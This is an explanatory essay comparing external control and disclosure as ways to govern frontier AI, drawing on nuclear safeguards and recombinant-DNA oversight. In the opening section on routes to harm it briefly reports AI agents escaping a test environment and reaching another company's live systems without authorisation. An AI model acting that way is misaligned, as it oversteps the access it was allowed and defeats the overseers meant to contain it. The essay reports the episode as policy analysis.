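# Institutional control and transparency as ways to reduce the risks of frontier AI

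## The two approaches and how each is meant to reduce risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Few organisations can afford to develop such systems. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number in the United States at five to ten firms, and the cost of a system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Governments, researchers and the firms themselves disagree about how to keep these systems from doing serious harm, and two approaches compete. *Institutional control* gives a body outside the developer the authority to inspect, set conditions on, refuse or halt its work. *Transparency-based governance* requires developers to disclose their practices, test results and incidents, and leaves the response to others, such as customers, investors, courts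 and legislators.

### Four routes to harm

The most familiar route to harm is deliberate misuse, in which somebody uses a model to mount a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon. An AI system can also take actions that nobody authorised, even during a test. In July 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and reached another company's live systems. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites this episode in its case for outside supervision.

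Theft is a separate risk. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that stolen algorithmic secrets would let a foreign adversary build its own powerful models. Competition increases all of these risks because it rushes the people who test and secure the models. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a company can slow its own work but not its rivals', so a company that pauses alone may lose its lead without improving safety.

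The public can misuse a model only after its release, but a thief can steal a model, or an agent can escape, during *internal use*, meaning a developer's testing or use of a model inside the company before or without public release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that major unannounced internal uses could account for a disproportionate share of a developer's risk. Under either approach, a rule that takes effect only at release comes too late for these cases.

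### The dividing question and the range of measures

The two approaches differ in whether anyone outside the developer can forbid or halt the work. An arrangement that gives an outsider this power is a form of institutional control. Rosenbacke and colleagues reserve the word "control" for cases where identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. By that standard, a warning or a published report is not control. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that California's SB 53, a 2025 disclosure statute, covers reporting and not authority over deployment, so it falls on the transparency side.

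Whether a measure is compulsory doesn't determine which approach it belongs to. A law that fines developers for failing to publish is still a transparency measure, and a private contract that lets an outsider halt a training run is a control measure even though no statute requires it. The table lists the main measures roughly in order of strength.

| Measure | What it involves | Can an outsider stop the work? |
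|---|---|---|
| Publication | The developer publishes test results and a *safety framework*, its account of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks | No |
| Confidential report to the state | The developer tells an authority what it does not tell the public; this may include an *incident report*, a notice that a defined kind of failure has happened | No |
| Independent audit | An outside party checks whether the developer's claims are true and whether it keeps its commitments | Not by virtue of the audit |
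| Pre-release review | A government or appointed body examines the model before release | Only if the reviewer has power to block |
| Licence | The developer needs permission before it may train or release a model | Yes, by refusing or withdrawing permission |
| Inspection with *stop authority* | Inspectors watch the work as it goes on, and a named person or body can halt training, testing or release | Yes, at any stage within the inspectors' remit |
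| Public ownership | The state owns the developer or builds the models itself | The state decides as owner |

Developers already commonly publish the results of pre-release tests in a "model card" or "system card", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Licensing is much more demanding. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) defines a licence as authorisation for an activity that the law otherwise prohibits, and distinguishes it from registration, where an agency mostly records what a company files. To get an American licence for a vaccine, a manufacturer submits its laboratory and clinical studies and its draft labels, then waits while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews them and, in some cases, inspects the plant. Ball and Ramakrishnan place something like nuclear regulation at the strictest end of the range,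 with an operating licence for each site, continuous inspection and security clearances for staff. Public ownership gives the state the most power over the work, but it also merges the developer with the authority, which reopens the question of who outside the programme could halt it.

Audits fall between the two approaches because auditors have access and make judgements but don't decide what happens next. An audit makes disclosure more reliable if its report is published, and becomes part of a licence if the law requires passing it before release. Guha and colleagues find similar overlap across the range of regulatory approaches. For example, a disclosure requirement can work like a ban if it is expensive enough to meet.

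Rosenbacke and colleagues bring out what an auditor lacks by comparing one with a bank supervisor. The bank does not pay the supervisor or control the supervisor's funding. Everyone knows the ladder that leads from a question to a warning to an order, and at the top the supervisor can freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator who merely has a desk inside the laboratory has none of this, even with the right to publish. (Three of the authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the remedy. The distinction holds anyway.)

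### The conditions for disclosure to work

Disclosure prevents harm only if people act on the information. In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) describe an "action cycle": a law compels an organisation to produce new facts, users notice and act on them, and the organisation notices that reaction and changes its conduct. The results of a disclosure rule are hard to predict because users and the company choose how to respond, whereas a technical standard tells the company what to do. For a hazard in frontier AI, the cycle works only if the developer knows of the hazard, the duty to disclose covers it, the report is truthful, someone able to act reads it, and they act in time.

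Developers may not recognise the risks their own systems pose. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dangerous properties are likely to arise during training, which is also when developers find it hardest to tell what a model can do. OpenAI engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its significance only after an audit in July.

A rule fails to cover what it should when lawmakers define its scope badly. Many rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a *compute threshold* and counted in arithmetic operations. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that a California bill of that year, which set its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, would almost certainly not have covered it. In *The Limits of AI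 Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in laws on training data, which they call a specification gap. Legislators want to protect personal information or copyright but ask for summaries too general to do so.

The truthfulness of disclosures depends on somebody checking them. Shen and colleagues note that nobody can tell by querying a finished model whether people consented to the use of their data. Food labels, the usual model for AI disclosure, offer weak support for it. Guha and colleagues recount that American regulators gave up random sampling, and that in 1994 the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry.

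An accurate report may not reach anyone who will use it. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that hospital errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and it recommended public disclosure of serious errors. By 2004, the state disclosure schemes that Fung and colleagues examined had proved ineffective. Hospitals struggled to distinguish errors from ordinary bad outcomes, few people witnessed errors, and patients still chose hospitals on the advice of doctors and relatives. Consumer choice is also poor protection against the risks of frontier AI, because the people harmed by a stolen or misused model may not be its customers. The most important readers are therefore those with leverage over the developer, such as regulators, insurers and large buyers.

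Whether outsiders act on disclosed information, and soon enough, seems to depend a good deal on their legal backing. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a review of case studies of environmental information rules, found that these rules often failed to change conduct, and that the promising ones worked through legal mechanisms rather than persuasion or economic pressure. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined eighteen disclosure policies and found that such policies at their best improve markets and public debate, but are frequently ineffective or counterproductive. None of this evidence concerns frontier AI, where the disclosers are few and the expert readers unusually attentive, but it is a reason not to assume that publication will produce a response.

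### The conditions for control to work

Control relies on an authority's orders rather than on readers choosing to act on what developers disclose. It works only if the authority recognises the hazard, has jurisdiction, is willing to refuse, prevents developers from evading its orders, and avoids capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates.

Risks are hard to recognise because a general-purpose model has no single use to test. Guha and colleagues ask what the equivalent of a car crash test, which imitates common accidents, would be for a model with thousands of uses. They also ask how large an update should require a new licence. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, argues that if developers with full access cannot predict their models' failures, a government certificate offers at most a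 false sense of security. That is a fair objection to certificates, but it applies equally to disclosure, since a developer cannot report a failure it does not foresee.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that the First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs, though not enough to rule out regulation, and that a US agency must also show that it has statutory authority. An American licence does not bind a developer who works wholly abroad.

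An authority may also have a power and not use it. The Swiss financial regulator voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with the Boeing 737 MAX, where the regulator let the manufacturer check its own aircraft and two crashes killed 346 people. They test for regulatory capture by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension.

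Evasion is perhaps the easiest of these problems to solve while there are few frontier developers. A company might divide its research spending among several legal entities so that none crosses a regulatory threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for common control, and that such a split would be easy to notice among so few firms. Their reply is weaker for small developers who learn to match last year's frontier models cheaply.

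### What five conditions do to the odds

Suppose that each of five conditions holds 80% of the time, independently of the rest. All five then hold together with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or 33% of the time. This is an illustration and no estimate; the 80% rests on no measurement. Making one condition certain lifts the total only to 41%. For the whole chain to hold 80% of the time, each condition would have to hold about 96% of the time.

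The result depends on whether the conditions are independent. A well-run developer may both test thoroughly and report honestly, and if all the conditions held or failed together, the chain would hold 80% of the time. If every failure fell on a different occasion, the chain would never hold.

The same calculation applies to both approaches and favours neither, but the two chains are linked. An authority can demand information that a developer would rather keep private, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the public to rely on developers' own investigations for the foreseeable future, even under robust regulation. Licensing schemes therefore commonly require disclosure or registration first. If nobody knows of a hazard, the power to refuse a licence adds little until somebody has the means and the motive to look for it.

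### Two perverse effects

A duty to report can weaken a developer's motive to look for dangers in its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn of "quite perverse incentives" if a statute applied only to models with dangerous properties, because developers would gain by not investigating those properties. The same reasoning applies to a duty to report all findings, since a developer has nothing to report from a test it didn't run. It applies even more strongly to licensing, where a bad result can stop the developer from releasing its model. Part of the remedy is to make developers report their tests as well as the results. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers regularly disclose any major new capabilities or dangerous propensities, along with the tests they ran to find them.

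A government that can halt an AI developer can use that power to punish a critic or protect a favourite, and even an honest authority will refuse or delay some useful work. Guha and colleagues cite a median FDA review time for drugs of 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. The median for standard applications had fallen to 10.1 months by 2018, though researchers suspected that the agency had saved the time by accepting less evidence. In AI, waiting for approval may delay the release of a repair. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief on the same research, warns that licensing could also impede useful safety research and concentrate the market in a few well-resourced companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues would constrain whoever has the authority to order a stop through rules of evidence, time limits, a fast appeal and publication of every override. They concede that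 no rule removes the trade-off between disrupting safe work with a low threshold for stopping and letting danger through with a high one.

### What "better" has to mean

Saying that one approach better reduces risk means claiming that it avoids more harm than a stated alternative, at a stated cost. Guha and colleagues propose much the same test when they ask whether compliance is reasonably likely to materially reduce the harm at a feasible cost.

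A policy can change behavior without reducing harm. Fung and colleagues (2004) distinguish a policy's effects from its effectiveness. Nutrition labels, for example, changed what dieters bought, but some of them bought low-fat food that was high in calories. Counts of safety reports and refusals are weak measures of harm avoided for the same reason. Frequent refusals may reflect vigilant supervision or bad practice earlier in the process.

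Whether control or transparency appears to reduce risk more can depend on what each is compared with. In 2023 a course exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested that chatbots could help novices towards a pandemic pathogen. Guha and colleagues replied that Wikipedia gave substantially similar pointers, and that tighter control of laboratories and materials might do more good than control of models. Their finding about risk is out of date, since it concerned the chatbots of 2023. Their method is still sound, because a rule on models prevents only the harm that people could not have done as easily without them. A comparison can also mislead if it sets an ideal licensing authority against disclosure as companies actually practise it, or ideal disclosure against licensing as it would work in practice. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*,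 guard against this by listing what each proposal must assume to be true, including that its tools would achieve its aims. They found no consensus across five American proposals on which techniques work best.

The drawbacks include delay, compliance work and market concentration. Disclosure may also reveal details to an adversary or a competitor. Catastrophes are hopefully too rare to count, so evidence about harm avoided has to come mostly from how often the separate conditions hold, and from older technologies that governments tried to control or make transparent.

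## Nuclear technology: licensing, inspection and secrecy since 1946

People who want an outside authority over AI often point to nuclear technology. Governments license reactors, international inspectors track uranium and plutonium, and most states have promised by treaty never to build nuclear weapons. These arrangements developed after the failure of a much bolder plan to hand the dangerous parts of nuclear work to an international agency.

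### The plans of 1946

After American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, many people hoped that nations could outlaw the weapon and send inspectors to enforce the ban. Early in 1946 the US State Department put the problem to a board of five consultants. The consultants (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) concluded unanimously in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that inspection alone would not work. Historians call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the officials who chaired the two groups behind it.

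Inspection was difficult mainly because a country takes mostly the same steps towards atomic power as towards a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge its intentions. A single diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff as well as read instruments. Inspectors might also fail to recognise a factory that used an unfamiliar process. The board doubted that capable scientists would take such a dreary job.

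It proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits, run every plant that could supply a weapon, and do its own research so that it knew at least as much as anyone trying to evade it. States and companies could still do less dangerous work under licence. Ownership would make inspection much simpler, because any national uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that no state would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021).

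Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American version to the United Nations in June 1946, called the decision a choice "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). His plan would have returned mining and refining to private industry, punished violators swiftly and removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters. It would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States gave up little in the early stages. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the Americans could learn what the Soviets had and then walk away. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that all states first destroy their atomic weapons, within three months, and that each punish its own violators. In December ten members voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

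Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes would each have been enough to defeat the Baruch Plan. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and saw little reason to trade it away. Any sequence of stages favoured whichever side gave up its secrets or weapons last. Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, but the veto hardly mattered because the other signatories could respond to a serious breach with or without a vote. Better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. The number of bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

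Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a radical scheme for controlling AI can become official policy when the danger is vivid, but that some of its supporters will be cynical and others will drift away. They warn that the plan is a single case and differs from AI in many ways. States controlled early nuclear work, whereas private companies lead in AI, and the world had seen what the bomb did to two cities before the negotiations began. The plan failed before the authority was set up, so its history is evidence about how hard it is to agree on such a body, but not about whether the authority would have prevented an arms race.

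### What secrecy cost

The United States tried to protect its lead by controlling information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made whole categories of nuclear knowledge "born secret", or classified from the moment anyone thought of them, and gave the government a monopoly on fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction). According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, this system cut off legitimate research, deterred responsible private investment and strained relations with Britain. Officials used classification to silence critics. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in August 1949, with help from wartime spies.

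Withholding research can itself reveal information. When physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission before the Manhattan Project, the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov noticed their absence from the journals and took it as confirmation that a weapon was possible.

Secrecy also left the American government misinformed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, believed that the Soviets lacked good uranium ore and would need many years to build a bomb. Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Leo Szilard disagreed, but security rules kept them from arguing the point with policymakers. In January 1946 military planners drew up a war plan that called for 196 atomic bombs. At the end of that year the country had about seven. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the planners did not know the size of the stockpile.

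Openness also carried risks. In a letter submitted with the report by Barnard and colleagues, the supervising committee estimated that the disclosures required for negotiations alone could shorten a capable rival's five-year programme by up to a year. The Smyth Report, an official history of the bomb project, appeared in August 1945, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. But much of the harm from secrecy arose inside the government, where officials could have shared stockpile figures and debated the ore estimates without publishing anything. A confidential report to an authority avoids that harm only if both decision-makers and the experts who might contradict them can read it.

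### A regulator that promoted its industry

The 1946 act also created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which built the country's weapons. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors and also made the commission responsible for promoting and licensing the new industry. A utility needed one permit to build a reactor and another to run it, so the AEC had the power to refuse either. But it had a reason to approve them, because every refusal set back the industry it was supposed to promote.

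The conflict peaked in hearings that began in 1972 on the systems that cool a reactor's core in an emergency. Some government experts doubted the AEC's standards, and critics accused the agency of suppressing those doubts. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC, giving licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research, development and weapons work to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

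The split removed one conflict of interest, though it did not rule out regulatory capture. It may also have made the regulator too cautious, since an agency that answers only for accidents gains nothing from approving a useful plant. The NRC authorised no new power reactor for construction between 1978 and 2012. Licensing was only one reason, as demand for electricity also slowed, interest rates rose and gas became cheap.

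### How nuclear safeguards work

Abroad, a more modest arrangement took the place of Baruch's authority. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, with a mandate both to spread peaceful nuclear technology and to check that nobody diverted it to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) then obliged every member except the five recognised nuclear powers to renounce the bomb and accept the agency's *safeguards*, meaning accounting and inspection to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They work in five steps:

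1. The state declares its nuclear material and the design of each plant that handles it, and inspectors compare the design with the building.
2. The plant's operator measures what enters and leaves, and regularly takes a physical inventory of what is there.
3. Inspectors put seals on containers and install cameras, so that they can tell if anyone has moved material between visits.
4. Inspectors visit, compare the operator's books with its reports, count items, and weigh or sample some of the material themselves.
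5. The agency analyses any discrepancy and asks the state to explain it. If it cannot rule out diversion, its board can report the state to the UN Security Council.

The IAEA cannot close a plant or seize material, whereas a national regulator can withdraw a reactor's licence. IAEA safeguards are therefore a form of transparency rather than control, with disclosure that is compulsory and strongly audited. Any power to stop a violator rests with the Security Council and individual governments.

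The accounting depends on a simple sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

Measurements have errors, so a plant's measured stock can differ from its records even when no material has been diverted. The agency therefore needs to know how large a gap matters. It uses the *significant quantity*, roughly the smallest amount that might be enough to make a bomb. For plutonium that is 8 kg, which is more than the about 6 kg in the Nagasaki bomb because it allows for losses in manufacture.

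Suppose a plant separates plutonium from 800 tonnes of spent reactor fuel a year. Plutonium makes up about 1% of such fuel, so the plant handles 8,000 kg of it. If the measurement error on the yearly balance is also 1%, the uncertainty is

0.01 × 8,000 kg = 80 kg,

or ten significant quantities. If the 80 kg is a standard deviation, as accountants of nuclear material usually treat it, the problem is worse than it looks. An honest plant will often show a gap of that size by chance. To keep false alarms to 5% of honest years, assuming normally distributed errors, the agency must set its alarm at about 1.645 × 80 = 132 kg. To have a 95% chance of setting off that alarm, a thief would have to take about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

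Monthly balances would help. The plant handles about 667 kg a month, so a 1% error is about 6.7 kg, and by the same reasoning the smallest theft that could be reliably detected is about 22 kg. That is still nearly three significant quantities, and a thief could avoid detection by taking less each month. Large plants therefore need seals, cameras and frequent or continuous inspection as well as accounting. In 2003, for example, Japan acknowledged a discrepancy of 206 kg, about 3% of the plutonium that its Tokai plant should have separated since 1977, and attributed part of it to waste and radioactive decay.

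### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq was a party to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the material it had declared at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider access, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of it used electromagnetic separation, a method the United States had used in the Manhattan Project and long since abandoned. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors did not routinely enter.

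The accounting had mostly worked as intended for the material Iraq declared, but Iraq had kept the rest outside the system. Barnard and colleagues had feared this in 1946, when they wrote about factories nobody knew to look for. To address the problem, the IAEA's board approved a model *Additional Protocol* in 1997. A state that adopts it must also declare uranium mines, the manufacture of certain equipment, and fuel research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors may visit more places at short notice and take swabs that can reveal traces of undeclared work. About 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but a state can be a full member of the treaty without one.

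An AI inspectorate would have the same weakness if it examined only the models and data centres that developers declared. It would need an independent way of finding the others, such as records of chip sales and power use, or reports from employees.

### Whether the treaty restrained anyone

President Kennedy feared in the 1960s that 15 to 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) reports that only ten states have ever built or acquired them, although dozens could have, and that South Africa later dismantled its arsenal. This record is encouraging, but comparing it with a pessimistic forecast does not show what would have happened without the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Vermeer adds that Atoms for Peace, an American programme to share civilian nuclear technology, probably sped up proliferation but also produced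 many parts of the system that now restrains it.

The effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is hard to measure because states choose whether to join. If 80 of 100 countries had no interest in the bomb and joined, while the 20 that wanted one stayed out, members would have a perfect record even though the treaty had changed nothing. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by estimating how inclined each state was to accept such a commitment, then comparing similar states inside and outside the treaty. They found that members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

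This is better evidence than a comparison of raw totals, and it makes it hard to argue that the treaty merely attracted states with no interest in the bomb. It is not conclusive, because no dataset records governments' private intentions, and so few states have pursued a bomb that the result depends heavily on a handful of cases. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all ran weapons programmes while they were members. The treaty also came with export controls, alliances and the threat of sanctions, and a study of membership cannot show how much each contributed. The evidence therefore lends some support to the whole package, and much less to inspection or disclosure alone.

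### When inspection reveals too much

Even a state that intends to comply may have good reason to keep inspectors out. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that arms control is rare because of this problem. Monitoring must show enough to prove that a state is keeping its promise, but whatever it shows may also help an enemy to attack. An agreement is possible only if the inspected state can safely permit enough openness to reassure the other side. Otherwise the two sides cannot agree, even if both would prefer a deal to an arms race.

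The Soviet Union was in this position in 1946. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, remarked that it had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its atomic progress and of its uranium, and that the Baruch Plan asked it to show both at once. Inspectors could also have shown the United States where to bomb the Soviet programme. This fear was reasonable, because some American generals openly favoured a preventive strike during those years. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in the naval and military rivalries between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991.

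Governments can sometimes protect secrets by agreeing to verify a narrower fact. The Additional Protocol, for example, lets a state cover sensitive equipment while inspectors check what they came for. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that agreement is easier when outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and harder when the technology is so widespread in the economy and the armed forces that inspectors would see many unrelated secrets. Frontier AI is difficult on both counts, because its uses are hard to tell apart and inspections would expose too much else. Politics also affects the prospects. New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) describes how uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make rivals more willing to agree. States have also signed treaties without solving the inspection problem,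 as they did with the biological weapons treaty of 1972, which has no inspectors.

AI companies face a milder version of the Soviet Union's difficulty over inspection. An evaluator who sees enough of a frontier model to judge its safety may also learn how the developer built it, and the developer will worry that this information could reach others.

### Confidential review after Three Mile Island

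American nuclear companies set up a way to inspect each other after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police higher standards of its own, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year.

Roughly every two years the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each plant, including engineers from other utilities. The team watches people at work for about two weeks and gives the plant a grade. Only the company receives the full report, but INPO has announced grades at meetings of the industry's chief executives, where a poor one is embarrassing. A poor grade also costs money, because the utilities' mutual insurer, which requires its members to belong to INPO, takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. Owners also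 have a reason to care about safety at each other's plants (the political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*), because federal law makes every reactor owner contribute if the damages from an accident at any plant exceed that plant's own insurance.

The industry's record improved. By its own figures, the typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% after 2000. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but its effect is hard to isolate without a control group. The NRC also tightened its rules over the same years, and competition in electricity markets later rewarded plants that ran without interruption.

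Rees's account of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, suggests how much INPO depended on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant privately for years, with too little effect. In March 1987 the NRC found that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered a shutdown. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives soon left. Peer review can also miss things. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a deep hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage.

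INPO relies on disclosure, but the public sees little of what is disclosed. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily, partly because publishing them might lead the institute to stop providing them. Confidentiality encourages plant staff to speak frankly, but it also means outsiders must trust the institute and its members to act.

Insurance is the part that most easily carries over to AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) proposes a mandate that would lead to a single specialised insurer for catastrophic accidents, ideally a mutual owned by the few major AI developers. The insurer would have reason to monitor its members and charge careless ones more. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the research.) Peer review may transfer less well. American utilities in 1979 were mostly regional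 monopolies with little to lose by showing each other their control rooms, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers, and their safety problems can reveal how their models work. An industry-run AI regulator modelled on those in American finance would face the same problem.

### Would an IAEA for AI work?

Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed an international body like the IAEA for AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has cited the agency as a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes the most detailed case. In its proposal, national regulators would review large training runs, audit data centres and eventually approve the release of risky models. An International AI Agency would check that each country's regulatory system met a common standard, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips.

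Belfield's argument relies on the physical scale of frontier AI. A training run needs huge numbers of specialised chips in buildings that draw as much power as a city, and few companies can afford one. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers worldwide, whereas the sensitive nuclear goods already under government control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Inspectors might also be able to check for undeclared training runs without seeing a company's secrets. Under one proposal, an auditor would send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor would learn nothing about what it was computing. If this worked at scale, it would ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

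AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no equivalent of plutonium. Despite export controls, smugglers have already moved large numbers of advanced chips into China, and Chinese firms have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. Better algorithms reduce the need for chips, and companies profit by spreading their models widely. The commentary adds that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. It favors technical standards and regulation by the bodies that already oversee particular uses, such as medicine and aviation.

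The two sides are partly addressing different dangers. Belfield's control points are strongest where a company is training a new frontier model, while AI Frontiers is most persuasive about models that already exist. Material accounting can reveal a theft of plutonium if the measurements are good enough, because less plutonium remains, but an inventory of chips or files can't reveal that someone copied a model's weights, because the original is still there.

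The threshold would also have to move as training methods improve, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium is about as dangerous now as it was in 1957. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability each year. A rule that covers models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations would then not cover an equally capable model trained with 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations three years later. Regulators could lower the threshold, but each cut would bring in more and smaller developers, reducing the advantage of having only a few large firms to watch. Belfield concedes that the case weakens if algorithms improve greatly or if developers learn to spread training across many sites.

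Vermeer argues that the choice depends on how AI develops. A nuclear-style system suits AI that could cause broad harm, takes great resources to acquire and relies on physical assets that outsiders can monitor. AI that is just as dangerous but easy to obtain would need something closer to the rules for genetic engineering. Chip controls could still slow other developers in catching up with the frontier, which would give a government time to prepare defences.

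Belfield would also give the new agency the IAEA's two jobs, spreading the benefits of the technology and policing it. Promotion gives states a reason to join, but combining it with policing recreates, at the international level, the conflict that led Congress to break up the AEC. A larger obstacle is that the countries that matter most are great powers. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, observe that IAEA monitoring applies largely to regional powers, and that great powers have never submitted to anything so invasive. They find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The United States and China are both nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, so the treaty has never required either of them to accept the kind of inspections that an IAEA for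 AI would involve.

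## Biotechnology: self-regulation, oversight committees and an unverified treaty since 1975

Nuclear inspectors can account for plutonium because it is scarce and does not multiply. This is harder with organisms, which multiply and are often kept in ordinary university laboratories, so governments have had to control dangerous biological work in other ways. The United States has relied mostly on scientists' own committees and on conditions attached to research grants. Internationally, governments signed a treaty against biological weapons, but it has no inspectors.

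### From a voluntary pause to the NIH guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a harmless microbe might acquire a cancer gene or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments, and laboratories in universities and industry complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated danger.

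The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice at an open bench to a sealed laboratory with airlocks and filtered exhaust. They also included biological containment, the use of bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. The required combination depended on the source of the DNA and the organism that would carry it, and researchers could sometimes use a weaker microbe instead of stricter physical containment.

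A national Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) advised NIH on the rules and on unusual experiments. Each institution appointed a biosafety committee, which assessed the laboratory and approved the work. NIH relaxed the guidelines several times between 1979 and 1983, as scientists learned that the risks were lower than they had feared.

NIH enforced the guidelines through its funding. Patterson (2000), who ran the responsible NIH office, told a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Amy Patterson, M.D* that NIH could suspend or withdraw its support from an institution that broke them. An institution that took NIH money for any recombinant DNA work had to follow the guidelines in all of it, including privately funded projects. According to BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association, the guidelines also applied to companies that collaborated with such an institution on human gene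 therapy. Compliance was voluntary for other companies. Congress considered several bills in the late 1970s that would have bound everyone, but passed none.

Accounts differ on how open the Asilomar meeting was. Issues in Science and Technology describes the group as almost entirely life scientists, while Vermeer cites Berg's recollection that lawyers, journalists and officials also attended. Both can be right, since the scientists set the agenda. They left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, and people who lived near the laboratories were not represented.

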